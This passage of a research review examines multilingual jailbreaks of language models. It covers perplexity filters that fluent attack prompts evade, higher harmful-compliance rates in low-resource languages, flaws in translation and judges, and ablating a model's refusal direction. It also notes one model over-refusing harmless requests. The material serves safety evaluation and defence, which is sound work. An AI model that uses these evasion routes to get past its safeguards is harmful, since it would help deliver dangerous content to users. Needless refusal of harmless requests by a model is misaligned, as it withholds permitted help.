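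Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this on recent models that anyone can download and run. They collected 100 fluent attack prompts from more than 40 public sources and sent them to six models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters. They applied a perplexity detector at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records, one for each combination of prompt, model and threshold. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the model gave a harmful answer.

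The 346 records include repeats, since the same 100 prompts appear 30 times each. At each threshold, an average of 69 out of 600 conversations ended in a harmful answer. Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 accounted for about nine-tenths of these, while OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 gave no harmful answers. The number of successful attacks therefore depends mostly on how well the models refuse, so it is less informative about the filter than the fact that the filter raised no alarms.

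That result is not very surprising, because Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent prompts whose perplexity is in the range of ordinary text. A detector that looks for high perplexity should miss them. The audit does show that such attacks are easy to find in public and still work on some recent models.

The audit also does not directly test the threshold of 1,000. Its five thresholds were 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, which are very unlikely to be ordinary perplexities. A large version of GPT-2 has a perplexity above 16 even on Wikipedia articles, so a filter with those thresholds would flag nearly everything. Pratap and colleagues say the detector uses a token ratio, so the thresholds are probably multiples of some baseline. They report that another 803 records went through a token-ratio heuristic, and again none scored above the threshold.

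They also argue that no threshold could catch these attacks without rejecting most harmless prompts. This is plausible, but their data cannot show it because they did not measure how often the detector flags harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas provide better support for the general point, because they included harmless prompts for comparison and found that the attacks written by people scored in the same range.

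### Counting pairs of tokens instead

Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the neural scoring model with a table of n-gram counts. They wanted a common standard for how natural an attack has to look, so that researchers could compare attacks on different chatbots fairly. Perplexity under each chatbot's own model is not comparable between chatbots, and explaining why a neural model gave a particular token a low probability is hard.

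Their model looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens. It uses counts from a trillion tokens of Dolma, a large and mostly English collection of text, which they cut up with Llama 2's tokeniser. In its simplest form, such a model estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) = number of times xᵢ follows xᵢ₋₁ ÷ number of times xᵢ₋₁ occurs

If *you* follows *thank* in 600 of 1,000 cases, its probability after *thank* is 0.6. Pairs that never occur in the collection also need a small probability to keep the perplexity finite. Counts let a researcher look up exactly which pairs made a prompt score badly. But the model predicts each token from only the one before it, so the score doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense as a whole.

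Boreiko and colleagues scored windows of eight tokens and set the threshold so that 99.9 per cent of natural text would pass. This gave a perplexity threshold of 38,276 (15.2 bits per token), which is higher than the 32,000 that uniform guessing over Llama 2's vocabulary would give. Only a window made up largely of very rare token pairs can exceed it.

For English requests the filter worked as intended and rejected 0.3 per cent. The researchers then applied the same threshold to translated requests:

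| Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Korean | 0.0% |

Llama 2's tokeniser can build German and Finnish words from pieces it learned mostly from English. Many of those pieces rarely appear next to each other in English text, which probably explains the high rejection rates. Finnish also has many long words with several endings, which produce more of these unusual pairs.

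The filter rejected none of the translated Korean requests, but it may detect very little in Korean. Llama 2's tokeniser has tokens for only a few Korean syllables and splits the rest into three bytes each. As with Amharic letters, some of these bytes are easy to guess, so almost any Korean text, including nonsense, probably gets a low score. A window of eight such tokens also covers fewer than three syllables. Testing whether the filter works in Korean would require garbled Korean prompts.

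### An English threshold in other languages

The same problem can arise with a neural scoring model, because its prediction quality and the number of tokens per sentence both differ between languages. Suppose an operator scores harmless English prompts and finds that their average surprisal per token is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 bits and a standard deviation of 1 bit. To flag 1 per cent of them, the operator sets the threshold at 8.33 bits, a perplexity of 321.

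The chatbot also has users who write in two other languages. The scoring model predicts language A less well than English, and the tokeniser splits both into pieces of similar size, so harmless prompts in A average 7.5 bits. Language B has its own script, which the tokeniser splits into bytes, and harmless prompts in B average 3.5 bits. The standard deviation is 1 bit for both A and B.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
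|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of a typical harmless prompt | 64 | 181 | 11 |
| Harmless prompts flagged at 321 | 1% | 20% | almost none |
| Perplexity of a garbled prompt, 4 bits above average | 1,024 | 2,896 | 181 |
| Is the garbled prompt flagged at 321? | yes | yes | no |
| Threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts | 321 | 908 | 57 |

The filter wrongly flags one in five harmless prompts in language A. It raises almost no false alarms in language B, but it also misses a garbled prompt that is as unusual for that language as the flagged one is for English. An operator who looks only at the overall false-alarm rate may see neither problem. If 90 per cent of prompts are in English and 5 per cent are in each of languages A and B, the filter flags 1.9 per cent of all harmless prompts, and more than half of those are in language A.

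This can happen even when the averages are the same. If harmless prompts in a third language also average 6 bits but have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the English threshold flags 6 per cent of them. The spread could be wider simply because the prompts are shorter, which makes their scores noisier.

The check that divides length by perplexity would be wrong in the opposite direction. In *Apples to Apples?*, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 49.77 on English sentences and 9.45 on Russian ones. If length means characters, a prompt with the English perplexity would exceed the example threshold of 89.79 at about 4,470 characters, and one with the Russian perplexity at about 850. The real lengths will differ because the library uses a larger version of GPT-2 and long prompts have different perplexities from single sentences, but a Russian user could still trigger this check with a much shorter message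 than an English user.

### What separate thresholds cost

In the example, giving each language its own threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to 1 per cent in every language. To set these thresholds, the operator needs harmless prompts in each language, preferably real ones, because translated encyclopaedia sentences may score differently from what users type. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten lie above a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. Similar precision at a rate of 0.1 per cent, which Boreiko and colleagues aimed for on natural text, requires tens of thousands of prompts. Collecting enough prompts is hardest in low-resource languages.

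The operator's software must also identify the language before choosing a threshold. This is difficult for prompts of two or three words, for closely related languages, and for messages that mix languages or use a script from another language. A Hindi message in Latin letters may have a very different score from the same message in Devanagari, and may need its own threshold. Code and mathematics raise the score in any language. The operator must recalculate all the thresholds whenever the scoring model or its tokeniser changes.

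A filter with equal false-alarm rates can still provide unequal protection across languages. In the language with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, flagging 1 per cent of harmless prompts takes a threshold of 9.49 bits, compared with 8.33 in English. A garbled prompt averaging 9 bits would then trigger the filter in English but not in that language. The operator could lower that language's threshold to catch the prompt, but the filter would then flag more harmless prompts.

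Boreiko and colleagues call for more balanced language data and better tokenisers, which would reduce the differences at their source. Until then, a false alarm does less harm if the flagged prompt goes to a second check, as Jain and colleagues suggest, than if it is blocked. But users of language A would still wait for that check twenty times as often as English speakers, unless they had their own threshold. If the second check is a classifier trained mostly on English, it may also be least reliable on the prompts it receives most often.

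## How often models fail safety tests in different languages

Chatbots tend to give harmful answers more often in low-resource languages than in English, but published estimates of the gap range from almost zero to about 80 percentage points. The estimates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because researchers translate the requests, judge the replies, and count nonsensical replies in different ways. A researcher who wants to predict safety failures from perplexity first has to choose which estimates to use.

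### The findings of 2023

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach tested whether translation alone could get harmful requests past GPT-4. They translated each request from English, sent it to the model and translated the reply back, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Under 1 per cent of the requests succeeded in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a success rate of 79 per cent in low-resource languages, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports a rate below 15 per cent in high-resource languages.

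The 79 per cent figure combines results from several low-resource languages. A request counts as successful if it worked in at least one of them, so an attacker would need several attempts to match that rate. Zulu, the most effective single language, had a success rate of about 53 per cent.

Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a test set called MultiJail from about 300 harmful English requests and their translations. When they sent only these requests, harmful replies were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When they added a malicious instruction in English, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies 80.92 per cent of the time and GPT-4 40.71 per cent, but those rates reflect the added instruction as well as the language.

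Safety training seems to have opened the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, at least in one model of that period. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 77.4 per cent of requests in high-resource languages and 80.4 per cent in low-resource ones. After the training that turned it into a chatbot, the rate fell to roughly a third in high-resource languages but only to 57.0 per cent in low-resource ones. Another training method tested in the study cut the rate by 14 per cent in high-resource languages and not at all in low-resource ones.

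### Newer models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested three small instruction-tuned models from 2024 in 14 languages, as groundwork for a study of how models represent refusal internally. They put 572 harmful requests through Google Translate, translated the replies back into English, and used an automatic classifier called WildGuard to decide whether the model had refused or complied. These are the percentages of requests with which the models complied in eight of the languages:

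| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The models complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba than in any other language tested. Among the other languages, the amount of available text is a poor predictor of how often the models complied. For example, all three complied more often in Japanese than in Thai, although far more text exists in Japanese.

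Other tests of the same Llama model produced very different numbers. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and found that 6.0 per cent of responses were unsafe in English, 45.0 per cent in Swahili and 54.0 per cent in Bengali. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used 75 HarmBench requests and found no unsafe responses in English, 10.7 per cent in both Swahili and Bengali, and no more than that in Yoruba. One test used GPT-4o to judge the responses, and the other used a much smaller classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B.

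*A Translational Note* compares its average of 9.3 per cent over five languages with the 2023 figure of 79 per cent and calls the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be right, but the comparison is weak because the figures come from different models and judges, and the older one combines several languages instead of averaging over them.

Some models show almost no gap between languages on plain requests. In Atil and colleagues' HarmBench tests across ten languages, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses 3.0 to 8.0 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did so 1.5 to 6.0 per cent of the time. The differences were large among open models. Across all the models, unsafe responses were more common in languages where the models did worse on general tests (a rank correlation of −0.70).

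Recent open models vary just as much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, found that four models gave harmful answers to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it is too cautious. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32 to 45 per cent of the harmless requests that were paired with harmful ones, while Qwen3.5-27B was hard to attack on HarmBench but refused fewer of the harmless requests.

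*Lumen-bench* (2026) tested 30 tool-using models on the same scenarios in several languages. Under one set of instructions, 14 models failed more often in Hindi than in English, four failed less often, and 12 tied, mostly because they never failed in either language. Which languages differed clearly from English depended on the instructions.

The widest of these comparisons is by Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, who tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone counted only requests that a model had answered safely in English:

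bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English

This excludes requests that the model answers harmfully even in English. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 per cent. The failures clustered in certain language families, in broadly the same pattern for all the models. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier analysis by the data company Welo Data, found that a language's basic word order had no meaningful effect. It attributes the differences between families to how much data each family has and how well models cover it.

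### Refusal, harmful help and deflection

Studies that sort replies into only two categories must put deflections in one of them, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives harmful help with 15 and deflects 25. Its unsafe response rate is 15 per cent. If everything except a refusal counts as compliance, the rate is 40 per cent. If the researchers discard the deflections, it is 15 out of 75, or 20 per cent. WildGuard classifies replies only as refusal or compliance, which may have inflated the figure of 82.9 per cent for Yoruba. Atil and colleagues label nonsensical replies "invalid" and don't count them as unsafe. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, is stricter and rates a reply as low in safety if it avoids harm only because the model failed to understand the request.

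Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, recorded the three outcomes separately. They tested 16 models in English and six African languages (Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba), and some of the models in Xhosa too. People corrected the machine translations, and GPT-4.1 labelled the replies. The table shows how the percentages changed from English to the average of the six African languages:

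| Model | Harmful help | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 → 38.1 | 56.3 → 17.8 | 3.8 → 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 → 23.5 | 79.0 → 60.7 | 4.5 → 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1 → 15.6 | 64.8 → 75.5 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
| Average of all models | 15.8 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 |

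Harmful help and refusals need to be measured separately. GPT-3.5 gave no more harmful help in African languages than in English, but its refusal rate alone would suggest that its safety training had mostly stopped working. It was giving irrelevant answers instead of refusing. Such deflection rose for 15 of the 16 models, while harmful help rose for ten and fell for six.

The conclusion that African languages mainly raise deflection depends on the requests, however. TukaBench includes 100 requests translated from JailbreakBench, a standard English collection, and 343 that people in Nigeria wrote about local matters. Averaging the nine models whose rates Akinode and colleagues list by language gives the following percentages:

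| Requests | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from JailbreakBench | 6 | 15 | 2 | 11 |
| Written locally | 22 | 20 | 8 | 23 |

Harmful help rose by slightly more than deflection for the standard requests, while only deflection rose for the local ones. One likely reason is that the researchers had discarded local requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The remaining ones already got many harmful answers in English, so translation had fewer refusals to weaken.

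Better understanding of a language can make a model less safe in it. xAI's Grok 3 deflected 50.2 per cent of the local requests in Amharic and gave harmful help with 13.1 per cent. Its successor, Grok 4.3, deflected 27.4 per cent but gave harmful help with 18.4 per cent. Models deflected far more in Amharic than in Hausa, which has a similar amount of text. Akinode and colleagues suspect the difference comes from Amharic's script, which tokenisers split into many pieces. Such splitting can also lower a prompt's perplexity, as with GPT-2 in Russian, so a model may poorly understand a prompt that has low perplexity.

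Low rates of harmful answers are ambiguous for the same reason. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18 per cent of requests in English and 41 per cent in Yoruba. Another model, Aya 101, had a rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. According to the paper, such a drop should not be taken as a sign of safety without a further check on the replies.

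Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, also found that language affected the relevance of replies more clearly than their harmfulness. They sent 47 MultiJail requests to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10 per cent of requests in any language, with 17.4 per cent in Zulu and 13.0 per cent in Swahili. The mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies differed significantly between languages. The difference in harmful replies alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but with so few requests this is weak evidence that language makes no difference. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful replies in English.

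Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83.49 per cent that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. That figure is close to ChatGPT's average with the malicious English instruction, so it probably comes from tests that used that instruction. If so, the improvement on plain translated requests since 2023 is smaller than it appears from this comparison.

### Plain requests and attacks

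Most of the results so far are for plain requests, but Atil and colleagues also applied two published attack methods, here called A and B. The table shows their HarmBench rates, averaged over six models. The high-resource languages are English, Spanish, German and Chinese, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
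| Plain requests | 8% | 28% |
| Attack A | 52% | 37% |
| Attack B | 62% | 64% |

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer with plain requests but more vulnerable to attacks. The averages clearly support this for attack A, but the models differ too much under attack B for a general rule. Under attack B, Qwen 2.5 7B responded unsafely 99.0 per cent of the time in English and 58.0 per cent in Telugu, while GPT-4o did so 15.0 per cent of the time in English and 82.0 per cent in Bengali.

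An attack may work less well in a low-resource language because the model has to follow a complicated prompt before it can do anything harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) offers some evidence. On a collection of adversarial prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate was 41.1 percentage points higher in Bengali than in English. When it didn't refuse, its replies averaged 55 out of 100 for harmfulness outside English, compared with 73 in English. A judge rated 99.7 per cent of the translated prompts faithful to the original intent, so the researchers think the model was less able to follow the long role-play scenarios outside English. They recommend reporting results for direct and adversarial requests separately.

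A perplexity that predicts failures on plain requests could therefore fail to predict them under attack, or predict them in the wrong direction.

### Translation errors

If a translation loses the harmful meaning, a harmless reply is not evidence that the model is safe. Most test sets could have this problem. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, identifies reliance on translated English prompts as a recurring pattern. Government testers also translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages in a joint exercise led by Singapore, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

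Marx and Dunaiski checked their machine translations by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the originals. They kept only the best translations, which left 47 of the 314 MultiJail requests and 55 of 537 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards harmful content. In these conversations, harmful response rates in English ranged from 52.7 to 83.6 per cent, depending on the model. Rates in Afrikaans were close to those in English. Rates in Zulu and Xhosa were lower, but more of the replies were unrelated.

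The correlation between translation quality and the rate of harmful replies was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the quality measure. Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor. But such high correlations suggest that they compared averages for the four African languages, and four data points are weak evidence. Zulu and Xhosa, which had the worst translations, also have the least text available, so the models may be worse at those languages.

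They then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. The table shows the average rate of harmful replies on three models:

| Language | Automated conversation | Human conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Better translation cannot explain the increase of 15 percentage points in English, where nothing was translated. The speakers could also adapt to the model's replies, which the automated test could not do. This alone might account for the gains of 12 to 13 points in Zulu and Xhosa. Success rates also varied widely between speakers, from 29 to 79 per cent in Zulu.

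Migone encountered a related problem on a larger scale. Ranking the languages by bypass rate gave largely the same order across models, but that order is confounded with degenerate translations, so it may partly reflect where machine translation fails. The differences between models in how they handled the languages remained under every control.

Even perfectly translated requests may not represent what people ask. When Akinode and colleagues adapted the JailbreakBench requests to African settings, GPT-4o's rate of harmful help rose from 3 to 23 per cent in English alone, although the adapted requests are not exact equivalents of the originals. *How I Aligned Your Model*, by contrast, found that cultural adaptation lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench across its languages for five of seven leading models.

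### Judges that misread the language

Researchers usually have another language model label the replies, and that model may be no better at the language than the model under test. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each language label five models' replies to 50 requests, then compared the majority label with GPT-4.1's. The labels matched for 79.8 per cent of replies in Swahili, 69.5 in Hausa, 60.6 in Yoruba, 57.8 in Igbo and 57.0 in Amharic. Newer models' labels matched the majority only slightly more often overall, at 69.5 per cent for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 65.1 for GPT-4.1.

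Errors of this size can make failure rates appear to differ between languages when they don't. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of requests in both English and Igbo, and the judge catches 80 per cent of them. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies in English and 10 per cent in Igbo, the measured rates would be 5.0 per cent in English and 13.5 per cent in Igbo, making the model look nearly three times as unsafe in Igbo.

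Translating replies into English before judging them adds errors. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared harm labels for the same replies in the original language and in translations by two systems. For Igbo, agreement between versions ranged from 74.4 to 82.9 per cent. Atil and colleagues judged replies in the original language because this was more accurate in their early tests, whereas Wang and colleagues judged translations.

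Tokenisation can also distort the result, because researchers often limit the length of replies in tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used a limit of 768 tokens and reports that this cut off more replies in other languages than in English. A 600-token reply in English would fit, but the same reply in a language that needs twice as many tokens would lose more than a third of its length. The remaining text may be too incomplete to count as harmful, which would make the language look safer than it is.

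### Rankings that change with the method

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that a single success rate mixes several causes of failure. Rankings based on such a rate can also be fragile. Using the same responses, Migone calculated bypass rates under three schemes for conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes.

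An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 requests, model A answers 90 safely in English but answers 27 of those unsafely in another language, a bypass rate of 30 per cent. Model B answers 70 safely in English but 18 of those unsafely in the other language, a rate of 26 per cent, so B looks safer. On the 60 requests that both models answer safely in English, however, A gives 12 unsafe answers in the other language (20 per cent) and B gives 15 (25 per cent), so A looks safer.

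The ranking of languages within one model also depends on the benchmark. On plain requests from HarmBench, Atil and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B failed more often in Turkish (26.5 per cent) than in Swahili (17.0 per cent). On plain requests from AdvBench, the order reversed, with failure rates of 7.9 per cent in Turkish and 36.2 per cent in Swahili.

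## Whether perplexity predicts a safety failure

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether perplexity predicts safety failures across languages. A brief literature search found no study that reports both the perplexity of harmful prompts and the rate of unsafe responses for a range of languages. The argument for a link is based on unfamiliarity, and the evidence on its premises is indirect and mixed.

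### The argument from unfamiliarity

The argument goes like this:

1. A harmful request in a low-resource language is unfamiliar to the model, so it has a high perplexity.
2. Safety training did not reach requests this unfamiliar, so the model has not learned to refuse them.
3. The model still understands the request.
4. It therefore helps where it should refuse.

Steps 2 to 4 apply a hypothesis from Wei and colleagues (2023), who called this kind of failure mismatched generalisation. Training on huge amounts of text gives a model abilities that extend to many kinds of input, while safety training covers far fewer kinds. A harmful request can succeed if the model's abilities extend to it but its safety training doesn't. The hypothesis applies to any unusual input, not just other languages, and doesn't depend on perplexity.

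Text that a model predicts badly is not necessarily text that its safety training missed, though using perplexity to predict safety failures requires assuming so. A model may predict Polish very well after training on billions of Polish words, even if every refusal in its safety training was in English. A harmful request in Polish would then have low perplexity but still lie outside the safety training. Conversely, developers could add Zulu refusals to the safety training of a model that still predicts Zulu badly.

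The Llama 2 results in *The Language Barrier* support step 2, because safety training helped much less in low-resource languages. But we would expect the same result if the safety training contained few examples in those languages, regardless of how well the model predicted text in them.

A failure doesn't require unfamiliar wording either. The fluent attack prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected got harmful answers from some models without triggering a perplexity detector. Step 1 can also fail when perplexity is measured per token, because it may be low in a script that the tokeniser splits into bytes. Comparing a sentence's surprisal with that of its English version measures unfamiliarity better here.

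### Why harmful help can rise and then fall

Steps 2 and 3 pull in opposite directions as a language becomes less familiar. The model may refuse less often, but it also understands less, and it can't give much harmful help with a request it doesn't understand:

harmful help = share of requests understood × share of those that the model does not refuse

In the following invented example, sentence surprisal is higher in language A than in English, and higher still in language B. The model deflects every request it doesn't understand.

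| | Understood | Not refused, if understood | Harmful help | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 3% | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Language A | 80% | 40% | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Language B | 15% | 80% | 12% | 3% | 85% |

Harmful help increases with surprisal from English to A but decreases from A to B, so a researcher who tests only one of these pairs will miss the reversal. Refusals fall across all three, from 96 per cent in English to 48 in A and 3 in B. Surprisal could therefore predict refusals well but harmful help poorly, and counting every non-refusal as a failure would hide the difference.

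Real models also refuse some requests they only partly understand, perhaps because of a single alarming word. This moves some replies from "deflected" to "refused" but doesn't change the number that give harmful help.

The example also suggests that harmful help might increase as models improve. If a new version understands 60 per cent of requests in language B but is no more likely to refuse the ones it understands, harmful help rises from 12 to 48 per cent. This happens even though the language has become more familiar to the model and its surprisal has probably fallen. To keep harmful help at 12 per cent, the developers would have to raise the refusal rate for requests the model understands from 20 to 80 per cent. Grok's replies in Amharic changed in this direction between versions, with less deflection and somewhat more harmful help.

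### Separating a hard language from a hard prompt

Zhang and colleagues used 1.9 million responses to separate several reasons why a model might answer a request unsafely. They sent the 315 MultiJail requests, in ten languages, to 16 commercial models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Most models ran under several settings for randomness in word choice, which made 61 configurations in total, and each answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the replies.

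The analysis uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the "pupil" is a model configuration and the "question" is a harmful prompt:

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ · [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θⱼ, the general safety of model j
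- δⱼL, how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English
- βᵢ, how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English
- γL, how much harder language L makes every prompt, for all models
- τᵢL, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language, which the researchers call the cross-lingual safety gap
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones

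If θ is 2, β is 0 and α is 1, the probability of a safe response in English is 88 per cent. In Swahili, if δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.5, the probability falls to 77 per cent for an ordinary prompt and 31 per cent for a prompt with a gap of 2.

The data alone can't determine how much of the difficulty belongs to the language and how much to individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that most gaps are close to zero, and they chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language as fixed points. In simulations, this method worked well when as many prompts were harder in other languages as were easier. But when half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60 per cent of the chosen prompts were unsuitable, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice. The division between γ and τ is therefore less certain than the failure rates.

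### Models that fail most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Some of these configurations are the same model with different settings, as all four DeepSeek ones are. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration of each of the 16 models, English had the highest failure rate for six.

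Across the Grok configurations, 22.0 per cent of replies were unsafe in English, compared with 15.4 per cent in Javanese, 14.7 in Swahili and 12.3 in Bengali. Grok almost certainly predicts English better than the other three languages, so for these models unfamiliarity would wrongly predict the fewest unsafe replies in English. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second collection of requests.

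Poor understanding could have produced the same pattern, as in language B above. To check, the researchers had another model look for replies in which Grok had failed to understand the language. It found them in 2.2 per cent of cases, and excluding them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. Grok seems to have understood these requests and refused more of them than it did in English. But the check was fairly narrow, because it would miss a reply that engages with the topic but misunderstands the request.

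Zhang and colleagues argue against unfamiliarity as the explanation for their results, first because it predicts the opposite of what happened in the 22 configurations. This is convincing for those configurations but doesn't settle the question for the other 39, many of which were less safe outside English. They also argue that unfamiliarity is a property of the prompt that all models share, so it can't explain differences between model families. This argument is weaker because unfamiliarity also depends on the model. A Bengali request may have much higher perplexity under one company's model than under another's.

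Zhang and colleagues found no sign that particular prompts become less safe when their translations take more tokens. The correlation between a prompt's gap and the number of tokens in its translation relative to English was 0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, they did not measure surprisal, which is different from token count.

Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gaps, although bad translations caused some of the largest ones. For example, the Bengali version of a question about how to hot-wire a car is about how to warm one, which gives a model little reason to refuse. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

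### How much the language adds to a prediction

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predict whether a response is safe. The AUC in the table is the AUROC used earlier, and here it measures how well the predictions rank safe responses above unsafe ones. The middle column shows predictions for randomly selected missing responses, and the last column shows them for a language the researchers left out of the data entirely.

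| Information used | AUC, random responses | AUC, unseen language |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the language | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Failure rate of the model | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Failure rate of the model in that language | 0.711 | 0.500 |
| Failure rate of the prompt in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 |
| Item response model without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 |
| Full item response model | 0.939 | 0.875 |

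The language alone predicts a safety failure hardly better than guessing, and knowing the language as well as the model raises the AUC from 0.701 to only 0.711. Perplexity averaged over all the prompts in a language has one value for each model and language, so it could not have done noticeably better than 0.711 on these data. Perplexity would have to distinguish between prompts in the same language to be of much use.

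This result may not carry over to small open models. The commercial models in the study mostly had low failure rates, and the gaps between languages were modest compared with the gap between English and Yoruba in Wang and colleagues' tests. Knowing the language would help predict a failure far more if a model refused almost everything in one language and almost nothing in another.

The item response model reaches an AUC of 0.875 on an unseen language by using how safe each model is and how hard each prompt is, both learned from the other nine languages. The prompt-specific gap adds nothing here, because nobody can estimate it without data from the new language. Surprisal could take its place, since a researcher can calculate it before collecting any replies. It would be a useful predictor if adding it raised the AUC above 0.875.

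### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have detected that the request is harmful, or it may have detected this and still not refused. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these cases by looking inside the open models Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, extending a collection built by Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones.

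As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that points from harmless to harmful. A prompt's harmfulness score measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

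Removing this direction from the activations reduced refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 per cent in the other two models. It also distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, including some in which a model hardly ever refused. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all.

However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Adding the direction restored many of the refusals, although low-resource languages needed a larger addition. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that adds the direction when a request looks harmful and removes it when the request looks harmless. With 32 examples of each kind from the target language, the classifier raised the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless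 requests from an average of 34 percentage points to 54.5.

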